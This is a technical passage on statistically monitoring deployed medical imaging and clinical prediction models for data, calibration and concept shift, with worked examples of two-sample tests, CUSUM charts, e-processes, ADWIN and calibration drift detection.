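In further experiments with 4,000 images in each set, Kore and colleagues replaced some images in the new set with X-rays of patients from one group. Their test detected the change after they replaced 5% of the images with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35, but it required 30% for patients over 65. The younger group made up only 6% of the population, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled its share. Rarity does not explain every result, since an increase in inpatients was easier to detect than an increase in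 outpatients, although inpatients were three times as common.

Sample size mattered here too. Adding men produced a significant result only at 40% with samples of 4,000 images, and never with samples of 500. The COVID-19 comparison used only 500 images per sample, which suggests that the pandemic changed the data far more than these demographic changes.

Measured performance can also stay stable when real performance changes. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels a fixed mix of patients each month. Suppose it checks 90 men and 10 women, and the model is 92% accurate for men and 80% for women, so the hospital measures an accuracy of 91%. If the population changes from 90% men to 90% women, the true accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91%. A test on the inputs would show that the hospital needs to change its sample.

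### Significant but harmless differences

Data can also change greatly without any loss of accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. They divided each shift measure by its average for random batches of reference images, so that a value of 1 means ordinary variation. MMD was about 25 at both hospitals, while the Mahalanobis distance was about 130 at the first and 270 at the second. The classifier's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second, despite the larger Mahalanobis distance there. They tested 20 batches per hospital, but with only two hospitals, the study can't be used to estimate how often a large shift leaves performance intact.

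As with tests of single variables, a large enough sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. If scanner B's share rises from 16% to 18%, the best possible domain classifier is 51% accurate. With 10,000 held-out cases, z is 2 and the test detects a shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in its training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier's performance.

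*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that failing to reject the hypothesis of identical distributions is not evidence that they are identical. An equivalence test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that any difference is smaller than that margin.

Suppose a hospital decides to tolerate a domain classifier accuracy of up to 55%, which corresponds to a rise in scanner B's share from 16% to 26%. The classifier reaches 52%:

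| Held-out cases | Ordinary test | 95% upper limit for the accuracy | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not significant (z = 0.4) | 60% | Cannot rule out an important difference |
| 10,000 | Significant (z = 4) | 53% | Difference is below the margin |

The small sample triggers no alarm but cannot rule out even a doubling of scanner B's share. The large sample shows that the distributions differ, but by less than the hospital's margin. This conclusion applies only to differences that the domain classifier can detect.

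No general formula converts a shift into a loss of accuracy, so choosing the margin requires knowledge of the model. Doubling scanner B's share lowers accuracy by two percentage points if the model is worse on B's images, but has no effect if the model is equally accurate on both scanners. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* therefore recommends testing for a data shift first, then using labels to test whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance.

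Rabanser and colleagues suggest first labeling only the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling every case. In the scanner example, these cases would all come from scanner B, and the model's 80% accuracy on them would reveal its weakness on that scanner. That figure would overstate the drop in overall accuracy, because the model is still 88% accurate on the full batch.

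## Following the input stream over time with control charts

A two-sample test supports one decision about one batch. If a hospital repeats the test every day at the 5% level, it gets a false alarm every 20 days on average, even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. The Bonferroni correction does not help, because it requires a fixed number of tests and monitoring has no planned end.

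Control charts come from factories, where engineers use them to monitor production. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose them for hospital AI and adopt the engineers' distinction between common-cause variation, which is the ordinary fluctuation of a working system, and special-cause variation, which is an unexpected change. A well-designed chart keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen level and detects important changes as quickly as possible.

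The average run length is the mean number of observations before a control chart raises an alarm. It should be long when there is no shift, because any alarm is then false, and short after a shift, when it measures the delay before a correct alarm.

### The 3-sigma rule

Let $\bar x_t$ be the mean OOD score of all X-rays on day t. From a stable period, the hospital calculates the average $\mu_0$ of these daily means and their standard deviation $\sigma_d$. It then standardises each new day:

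$$z_t = \frac{\bar x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_d}$$

A 3-sigma chart, also called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when $z_t$ is above 3 or below −3. If the daily means are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days. The average run length without a shift is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370 days, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains.

The chart detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly, because each point uses only that day's data. If a new scanner raises the daily mean by one standard deviation, each day's mean has a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, and the alarm takes 44 days on average.

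Extra rules can speed up detection. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest an alarm when two of three consecutive days lie beyond two standard deviations, and their preprint adds a rule for seven consecutive days on the same side of the mean. But each rule adds false alarms. A fair coin takes 127 tosses on average to give seven identical results in a row, so the seven-day rule alone would cause a false alarm about every 127 days.

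### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. Adding up the raw values of z would not work, because their sum wanders ever further from zero even without a shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, explains the two corrections that make the sum usable. The chart subtracts an allowance k from each deviation and returns to zero whenever the evidence for a shift disappears. One sum looks for increases and another for decreases:

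$$S_t^+ = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k)$$

$$S_t^- = \min(0,\; S_{t-1}^- + z_t + k)$$

Both sums start at zero. The chart raises an alarm if $S_t^+ > h$ or $S_t^- < -h$, where h is the threshold. The journal version of the FDA study misprints the second condition as $S_t^- > h$, which is impossible because the lower sum never exceeds zero. Software that used the misprinted condition would miss every decrease. The preprint defines the lower sum as a positive number, for which an alarm above h is correct.

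Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 4, and a new scanner raises the daily mean by one standard deviation. The upper sum then grows by about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day and needs about eight days to reach 4. With ordinary daily fluctuation, the values could look like this:

| Day after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised daily mean | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
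| Upper sum | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes on day 8, although no single day comes close to the 3-sigma limit. The day after the sum was last at zero is an estimate of when the change began. Staff can check what the department changed around that date.

Tables published by the software company SAS confirm the estimate of eight days and show how often the chart would raise a false alarm. The values below are average run lengths in days, and those for the 3-sigma chart follow from the normal distribution.

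| Chart | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-sigma | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM chart raises fewer false alarms than the 3-sigma chart and still detects a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast. The 3-sigma chart is slightly faster only for very large shifts. According to Bourazas, practitioners often run both.

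The run length without a shift can also be approximated by a formula. For a single sum with b = h + 1.166, it is

$$ARL_0 \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}$$

For k = 0.5 and h = 4, this gives 338 days, close to the 335 in the SAS table. Running an upper and a lower sum together doubles the rate of false alarms, which halves the average run length to 168 days. The false alarms come at irregular intervals, and about one 30-day period in six contains at least one.

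The best allowance k is half the shift δ that the hospital wants to detect. For a normally distributed value z, the logarithm of the ratio of its density after the shift to its density without one is δ(z − δ/2), which is positive only if z exceeds δ/2. With k = δ/2, the chart adds up this evidence day by day, and for a given rate of false alarms no other chart detects a shift of that size faster on average. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones.

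An alarm may reflect a wider spread in the data rather than a shift in the mean. In an example from the course, doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean shortened the run length of an upper CUSUM chart from 200 to about 15 observations. In a hospital, a new mix of very typical and very unusual images could have this effect.

### The FDA framework

Zamzmi and colleagues combined these charts with feature distances. They compared features from an autoencoder, an ordinary classifier and a classifier trained with a contrastive method. For each image, they computed either the cosine similarity to the mean feature vector of the training images or the Mahalanobis distance from it. They flagged individual images whose scores were more than three standard deviations from the training images' average score.

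One task was to separate axial (horizontal) CT slices from slices in the other two directions. Another was to separate chest X-rays from other medical images, such as CT, ultrasound and bone X-rays. Each cell gives the percentage of OOD images flagged, then the percentage of ID images flagged.

| Features | CT, cosine | CT, Mahalanobis | X-ray, cosine | X-ray, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.4 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 91.2 / 5.6 | 90.5 / 4.9 |
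| Ordinary classifier | 98.5 / 17.0 | 97.7 / 15.1 | 98.4 / 0.9 | 97.1 / 1.5 |
| Contrastive classifier | 98.0 / 15.2 | 96.6 / 15.1 | 93.2 / 5.2 | 92.9 / 5.7 |

The CT values for cosine similarity come from the preprint. The journal's table lists 98.5 / 11.6 for the contrastive classifier, but its text gives 98.0 / 15.2, which also fits the reported accuracy of 91.3%.

In the remaining task, the ID images were adult chest X-rays, and the framework flagged 14.9% of them and 85.4% of children's X-rays. The other X-ray task also used adult chest X-rays as ID images, but only 0.9% of them exceeded the limits. The article does not explain the difference.

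Both CT slices and non-chest images are easy to detect. An image's header normally records its modality and orientation, so a simple rule could catch most of these errors. Zamzmi and colleagues also trained the CT classifiers on labelled examples of the slices they had to detect, which a monitor rarely has. The autoencoder, which compressed images without using those labels, found almost none of the wrong slices. The X-ray classifiers were trained only on healthy and abnormal chests, but a CT slice or an ultrasound image looks nothing like either.

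The children's X-rays are a harder and more realistic test, although they came from a separate collection. The framework also flagged 85.2% of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, almost the same share as for the children. It may have been responding to the source of the children's images as much as to the patients' age. Zamzmi and colleagues caution that an alarm does not identify the cause of a drift. The Spanish result also shows why a hospital should set its limits using local images.

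### Detection delay in the simulated streams

To test the charts, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT and non-chest streams, up to 1% of the daily images were OOD for the first 30 days, and the share then rose.

| OOD images | Share after day 30 | 3-sigma chart of daily means | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-axial CT slices | 3% to 5% | One alarm, on day 34 | Alarm after 2 days |
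| Non-chest images | 2% to 4% | No alarm | Alarm after 0 to 2 days |
| Children's chest X-rays | 3% to 5% | Not reported | Alarm within a day, but also false alarms before the change |

The delay for non-chest images is given as a range because the published figures differ for the same setting, k = 0.5. The delay is zero days in the journal version, one day in the preprint's text and two days in the preprint's table. For CT, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 lengthened the delay from two days to four.

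Zamzmi and colleagues counted no false alarms in the CT and non-chest streams for any value of k they tried. This is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because even a chart with an average run length of 168 days would raise no false alarms in most 30-day periods. The delays are whole numbers without a range, so each seems to come from a single simulated stream. Repeating the simulation many times would show how much the delays vary.

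*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) charts the share of mammograms that an AI model classifies as negative, which requires no labels. On average, a drift of 1.5 standard deviations triggered an alarm within five days, and false alarms were 293 days apart. The SAS tables give similar values for k = 0.75, with a delay of 4.7 days and 221 days between false alarms at h = 3, and 5.7 and 688 days at h = 3.75. A hospital can also start from an acceptable false alarm rate and use AIM-CU, an FDA tool that Prathapan presented at a conference, to compute the chart's parameters and estimate the delay for a given shift.

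### Why the tabulated run lengths can be wrong

The tables assume independent, normally distributed values with a known mean and standard deviation. Few clinical data streams meet these conditions.

OOD scores are often skewed, with many low values and a long upper tail. If single scores follow an exponential distribution, 1.8% of ID images exceed the 3-sigma limit, nearly seven times the 0.27% expected for normally distributed scores. Averaging reduces the problem, and the means of 100 such scores cross the limits about as often as normally distributed scores would. Prathapan and colleagues found that a CUSUM chart tuned to small shifts can also tolerate non-normal data. For single images or small batches, a percentile of past scores is a safer limit than a multiple of the standard deviation.

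The FDA framework flagged about 15% of ordinary CT slices, which is more than skew alone can explain. In any distribution, at most one ninth of the values (11%) lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The new slices must therefore have had a different average score or a larger spread than the training slices used to set the limits. As with other distance thresholds, the limits should be set using ID images that the network has not seen.

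#### The spread of images and the spread of days

According to the article, the 3-sigma limits for daily means also used the standard deviation of single images. The mean of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much, so these limits are ten times too wide. Suppose an OOD image scores ten single-image standard deviations above average. If 4% of the day's images are OOD, the daily mean rises by 0.4 single-image standard deviations, which is four standard deviations of the daily mean. That should trigger an alarm, but with limits based on single images, 30% of the day's images would have to be OOD to trigger one.

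Zamzmi and colleagues attribute the weak results of the 3-sigma chart to averaging, which obscures unusual images. Wide limits probably also contributed. If the charts used such limits and 3% to 5% of slices were OOD, those slices would have to lie 60 to 100 standard deviations from the average to bring the daily mean to the limit, which would make the CT task very easy.

Dividing the single-image value by √n can still underestimate how much daily means vary, because X-rays taken on the same day share staff, machines and sometimes patients. The hospital should compare the result with the actual spread of its past daily means.

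#### Small and changing volumes

A department may take 100 X-rays on a Monday but only 16 on a Sunday. The Sunday mean then varies 2.5 times as much, and limits that suit Mondays would flag about 23% of ordinary Sundays. Each day's limits therefore need to use a standard deviation calculated for that day's number of X-rays. Combining several quiet days gives a steadier mean but delays the alarm.

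When only a few images are unusual, the number of flagged images may be a better statistic than the mean score. Bourazas gives a CUSUM for such counts. If the normal share of flags is $\pi_0$, the chart should detect a rise to $\pi_1$, and $X_t$ of the day's m images are flagged, the sum and its allowance are

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + X_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{m\,\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi_1}}{\ln\frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi_1)}}$$

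For 100 images a day and a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 4%, the allowance k is 2.9, so three or more flags in a day raise the sum and two or fewer lower it. The allowance is proportional to the number of images m, so it shrinks on quiet days. The threshold must be calculated separately because the tables for normally distributed data do not apply.

#### Seasons and correlated days

To avoid an alarm every winter, Feng and colleagues recommend modelling the expected value from known sources of variation, then charting the residuals (observed minus expected values). The expected value for a Sunday in January could come from January Sundays in earlier years. One year of data is not enough to identify which patterns recur annually. A model that adjusts too quickly may come to treat a real drift as normal and raise no alarm.

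Neighbouring days also resemble each other for reasons other than season, such as an outbreak that lasts two weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM chart has a nominal run length of 200, but its run length without a shift falls to 38 when successive values have a correlation of 0.5. When the correlation is −0.5, the run length rises to 743 and the chart becomes slow to detect real changes.

The usual remedy is again to chart residuals, here $z_t - 0.5\,z_{t-1}$ for a correlation of 0.5. This restores the false alarm rate but slows detection, because subtracting half of yesterday's value also removes half of a lasting shift. A shift of one standard deviation in the original values becomes a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations in the residuals. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average delay rises from 8 to about 20 days.

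Monitoring software can create correlations between successive values. In *CheXstray*, for example, two successive 30-day windows share 29 days, so their results are almost identical. Treating these results as independent in a CUSUM chart would count the same X-rays many times.

#### Many charts at once

A hospital that charts ten independent features, each with a run length of 168 days between false alarms, will get a false alarm about every 17 days. To get only one every 168 days across all ten charts, it would have to raise the threshold h from 4 to about 6.3 on each. It would then take about 13 days instead of 8 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

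Charting several variables together avoids some of this problem. Hotelling's T² applies the Mahalanobis formula to a vector of values, and CUSUM also has multivariate versions. Feng and colleagues warn that with high-dimensional inputs, traditional charts can produce too many false alarms or miss real changes, so they recommend first reducing the inputs to fewer features. When many monitors run at once, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods allow more false alarms when there are also many correct ones.

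### Tests that stay valid at every look

Even if the data never change, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise an alarm. Other sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two tools used in these tests, e-processes and confidence sequences. An e-process measures the evidence against the hypothesis of no change. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals that remains valid however often someone looks at it. Staff can check such a test every day and stop whenever they like without invalidating the result.

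An e-process works like a bet in a fair casino. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each day by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. A gambler in a fair casino has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20, so a monitor that raises an alarm when its stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If the daily means are normally distributed and the suspected shift is one standard deviation, a suitable factor is $e^{z_t - 0.5}$. The logarithm of the stake is then the sum of $z_t - 0.5$, which is the upper CUSUM without the resets. In the eight-day example, this sum passes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 on day 6, two days before the CUSUM alarm.

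If the scanner had arrived after 100 uneventful days, the logarithm of the stake would have fallen to about −50 by then. Rising by 0.5 a day, it would have needed more than 100 days to recover. A CUSUM chart's statistic never falls below zero, so the chart reacts about as quickly after a year as after a week. A compromise is to start a new e-process every day and add up their stakes. If the alarm is set to go off at a total of 168, the average run length without a shift is at least 168 days, but a false alarm will eventually occur.

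Conformal test martingales apply the same idea without assuming a normal distribution. The monitor calculates a p-value for each new case by ranking the case's OOD score among those of earlier cases. If the inputs have not changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the factor 1/(2√p) has an expected value of 1. The monitor can keep a running product of these factors. A case with p = 0.04 multiplies the product by 2.5, so four such cases in a row raise it from 1 to about 39.

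*WATCH* (2025) extends this method with weighted p-values, which can allow for mild changes in the patient mix. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis from health records. A slight increase in young adults may be harmless, but a much older population or a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children could make the predictions unsafe. A monitor that checks only inputs might miss the microbe, just as it might miss the new drug in the X-ray example.

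A test that stays valid however often it is checked still needs realistic assumptions. Conformal p-values assume that, without a change, the cases are equally likely to arrive in any order. Seasons and outbreaks violate this assumption, so the stake, which measures the evidence of a change, can grow each winter even if every January resembles the last.

### Adaptive windows

Control charts need a reference period and, for CUSUM, a target size of shift. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, requires neither. It keeps a window of recent values and, as new ones arrive, tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a limit, the program reports a change and drops the older values. For values between 0 and 1, with $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer ones, the basic limit is

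$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where δ controls the rate of false alarms. With δ = 0.05 and 100 X-rays in each part, the means must differ by 0.31, almost a third of the possible range. With 10,000 in each part, a difference of 0.04 is enough. The window therefore grows while the data are stable, which makes the test more sensitive, and shrinks after a change.

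Zamzmi and colleagues list ADWIN as an option in their preprint but report results only for the 3-sigma and CUSUM charts. In the journal version, they argue that window methods detect small, gradual shifts less effectively than CUSUM. They also write that their charts adjust thresholds dynamically, but limits calculated from the training images stay fixed until someone recalculates them.

Fixed limits have an advantage when a scanner's image quality declines slowly over two years. ADWIN may report several small changes, discard the older images each time and use the degraded ones as its new baseline. A CUSUM chart with limits from the original reference period keeps comparing new images with those on which the hospital tested the model.

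## Detecting a changed relation between inputs and targets once labels arrive

If a new drug lowers patients' risk of death without changing their X-rays, a control chart of images or latent features cannot detect this concept shift, wherever its control limits are set. Detecting it requires labels.

### Why input monitoring misses a pure concept shift

Suppose a model predicts a complication from a single blood marker. A new treatment halves the risk for patients with a high level of the marker and doesn't change it for the rest.

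| Patients | Share | Model's prediction | Risk before the treatment | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Low marker | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

High marker levels are as common as before, so P(X) is unchanged. The locked model still predicts an average risk of 22.5%, but only 12.5% of patients now have the complication.

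A better input monitor would not help. Raw inputs, latent features and model outputs all depend only on X, so any statistic T computed from them has the same distribution before and after the treatment, and the same probability of triggering an alarm. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% will still trigger an alarm 5% of the time, whether it uses a hundred patients or a million. Accuracy estimates made without labels have the same limitation, because they depend on an assumption about P(Y|X).

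With labels, a small sample is enough. Among 200 patients, half of them with a high marker, the model expects 40 + 5 = 45 events, but about 20 + 5 = 25 occur. If the predictions were correct, the number of events would have a variance of

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 100 \times 0.24 + 100 \times 0.0475 = 28.75$$

and a standard deviation of 5.4. The shortfall of 20 events is 3.7 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about once in 5,000 samples.

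### Charts of residuals and loss

A residual is the difference between the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) and the predicted probability. A hospital can chart residuals like any other stream of numbers. Feng and colleagues simulated this for a model that predicts a patient's later blood pressure from current blood pressure and heart rate. At the 30th patient, they changed the average blood pressure slightly and the relation between the inputs and the later blood pressure more strongly. CUSUM charts of the two inputs and the residuals raised an alarm five patients later.

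Charting a model's error can be misleading. In the marker example, the mean squared error falls from 0.144 to 0.124 after the treatment arrives, although the model now predicts twice the true risk for half the patients. If the model predicts an event only when the probability exceeds 50%, it never predicts one, so its error rate equals the event rate, which falls from 22.5% to 12.5%. Both measures improve because events have become rarer, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

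Some widely used detectors depend on the error rate. The Drift Detection Method adds the error rate to its standard deviation and raises an alarm when the sum rises too far. Its successor, EDDM, checks whether the intervals between errors are getting shorter. Khan and Sadaoui consider it better at detecting gradual changes but sensitive to noise. Neither method would correctly raise an alarm in the marker example, because errors become rarer there. Charts of residuals avoid this problem because they show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

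#### A chart for predicted probabilities

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed a CUSUM chart for calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. The chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could use it with a commercial model. The user first specifies the miscalibration to detect, using the function

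$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The constant δ multiplies the odds of an event, and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. With both equal to 1, g(p) = p. For each patient, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under g(p) than under p:

$$W = \ln\frac{g(p)}{p}\ \text{ after an event}, \qquad W = \ln\frac{1-g(p)}{1-p}\ \text{ after no event}$$

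Suppose the hospital wants to detect a halving of the odds, so δ = 0.5 and γ = 1. A prediction of 40% then becomes 25%. Each high-marker patient with an event lowers the sum by 0.47, and each one without an event raises it by 0.22. While the true risk is 40%, the average change is −0.05, and the CUSUM stays near zero. If the true risk falls to 20%, the average change is +0.08, and the CUSUM rises.

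The limits have to adapt to the patients, because outcomes vary more on a day with many high-risk patients. At each time point, Franck and colleagues simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes, assuming the predictions are correct. They set the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated sums exceeds it. With a share of 0.5%, false alarms should be 200 time points apart on average, and in their simulations they were 205 to 234 apart. After they halved or doubled the odds, or made the predictions too extreme or too modest, a chart with one case per time point raised an alarm after 28 to 43 cases on average.

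Many medical models would need more cases than the simulation did. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas a model of surgical deaths mostly predicts very low risks. When the odds of the outcome halve, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% contributes less than one seventh as much evidence of the change as a patient with a predicted risk of 50%.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that separates photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. They had to recalibrate the network first, because its raw confidence scores were so extreme that the chart's sum rose from the start. They left planes and birds out of the training data and showed them to the network only after 8,000 other images. The chart raised an alarm 47 images later. The inputs had changed, and the network's probabilities were wrong for the new ones, but the correct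 label for a bird was "animal" throughout. An alarm about calibration therefore does not prove that P(Y|X) has changed, although the paper presents this case as concept drift.

#### Matching late labels to predictions

When labels arrive late, a monitor must compare each one with the prediction originally made for that patient. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) describes a detector that computes the error rate of earlier batches as their labels arrive, giving recent batches more weight. It combines this error rate with five other signals, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the model's uncertainty, in a modified majority vote. Only two of the six signals use labels, and the other four cannot respond to a pure concept shift, so a hospital that required most signals to agree would miss one.

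### Calibration drift

Two numbers can summarise calibration. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, and the calibration slope shows whether predictions are spread out correctly. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, keep a calibration curve up to date as outcomes arrive and use an adaptive window to detect growing errors. The method has four steps:

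1. Fit a curve that converts each prediction p into the event rate actually observed at that prediction. In its simplest form, the curve is c(p) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bu)), where u = ln(p/(1 − p)). The curve starts at a = 0 and b = 1 if the model is well calibrated.
2. After each outcome y, move the curve slightly towards it. With a step size η, add η(y − c) to a and η(y − c)u to b.
3. Record the gap between the prediction and the updated curve as that patient's calibration error.
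4. Pass these errors to ADWIN, which compares older and newer values. Raise an alarm only if the errors have grown, and use the patients in the newer window to update the model.

With a step size of 0.05, one high-marker patient without an event lowers the curve from 40% to 39.4% at a prediction of 40%. Over many patients, the curve in the marker example approaches 20% at a prediction of 40% and stays near 5% at a prediction of 5%. Its slope b falls from 1 to about 0.6, which means the original predictions have become too extreme. A larger step size speeds up detection but makes the curve follow chance fluctuations. Davis and colleagues adjust the step size automatically with Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks.

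ADWIN can be slow to detect errors as small as those in the marker example, where the average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.10. With its basic limit and δ = 0.05, ADWIN would need more than 700 new patients after 10,000 stable ones, even if the calibration curve adjusted instantly. The test on the total number of events needed only 200. Practical versions of ADWIN shorten the delay by using a tighter limit when the values vary little. ADWIN may take longer, but it also gives the hospital a set of recent patients for updating the model. Davis and colleagues report that these sets consisted mostly of patients from after the change.

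#### Ten years of surgical data

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then followed the models through about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, comparing a locked version of each model with one they recalibrated after alarms.

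| Outcome | Recalibrations | Years | Effect on the full population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Calibration and accuracy restored, sensitivity reduced |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |

Four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2014, only a year after the training data, so a new model may not stay calibrated for long. Another four came in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusual outcome rates. The study does not show how many alarms were false or how late they came, because nobody knows exactly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in these hospitals.

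### Changes within subgroups

A total over all patients can hide a change in a small group. Suppose 20 of 200 patients have a high marker, and the model expects 8 events among them and 9 among the rest. After the new treatment, about 13 events occur instead of 17, which is only 1.1 standard deviations too few. Among the high-marker patients alone, the shortfall is still just 1.8 standard deviations. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, it is 2.4 standard deviations overall but 4.1 in the high-marker group, so testing the group separately helps once it is large enough.

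Opposite changes in risk can also cancel out. For example, half of 200 patients might have a high marker. If their risk falls from 40% to 30% and the risk of the others rises from 5% to 15%, the expected total stays at 45 events. A chart of the average residual would not show these changes, even though the low-marker patients have 4.6 standard deviations more events than predicted. One remedy is to multiply each residual by the value of an input before charting it. The fluctuation tests that Feng and colleagues describe work similarly, by monitoring the average gradient of the model's training loss. For a logistic regression model, this gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, multiplied by the inputs.

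The surgical study shows how a large group can dominate the monitoring. Men had 91% of the operations. The locked pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, and recalibrating the model for everyone improved calibration more for men. The model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

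*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes a test for such local changes. The test compares the joint distribution of patient features and prediction correctness before and after deployment. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% among men and falls from 90% to 85% among women, the test can detect the change even if overall accuracy stays at 90%. However, a shift in the patient mix alone or an improvement in accuracy can also trigger the test.

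The paper also suggests searching for the subgroup, above a minimum size, in which the model's performance has fallen most. When many subgroups are compared, the search will find one where performance appears to have fallen, even if nothing has changed, because results vary by chance. The hospital should therefore confirm the finding on patients who were not part of the search.

### Joint tests of features and labels

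The methods for comparing batches of images also work with labels. A hospital can add the label to each patient's feature vector and apply MMD or a domain classifier to the combined vectors. This tests whether P(X,Y) has changed. If it has, the hospital still has to determine which part changed.

| Change in the marker example | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | P(X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with a high marker (covariate shift) | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
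| More patients with the complication, same markers in each outcome group (label shift) | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| New treatment (concept shift) | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

A joint test can respond to all three. Because P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X), a positive result shows a change in P(Y|X) only if P(X) has stayed the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* explicitly assumes that P(X) is unchanged, but a hospital can't establish this from a non-significant test on the inputs alone. If the input test lacks power, the joint test may be responding to a small covariate shift that the input test missed.

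To identify the cause, the paper recommends testing for label shift first and running the joint test only if P(Y) has not changed. But the new treatment lowers the event rate from 22.5% to 12.5%, so a test of P(Y) would also detect a change. A hospital that stopped after that test would wrongly conclude that it had a label shift.

When both kinds of shift may be present, the paper suggests comparing the features separately for each outcome, since label shift leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. This works in principle but needs many labels. In the marker example, the share of patients with a high marker falls from 89% to 80% among those with an event and rises from 39% to 46% among those without. With 200 new patients, of whom 25 have an event, these differences are only 1.4 and 1.9 standard deviations, even if the old shares are known exactly. By comparison, the total number of events differed from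 the prediction by 3.7 standard deviations. A change in P(X|Y) also does not prove concept shift, because covariate shift can cause one too.

Feng and colleagues describe tests that target P(Y|X) more directly. For each possible date of change, the tests refit the model to the patients after that date and measure how much better the refitted model explains their outcomes than the original does. The generalised likelihood ratio test raises an alarm if the largest of these improvements exceeds a limit. In the marker example, the refitted model would predict about 20% and 5% instead of 40% and 5%. An increase in high-marker patients alone would not cause an alarm, because the original predictions would still be correct for every patient.

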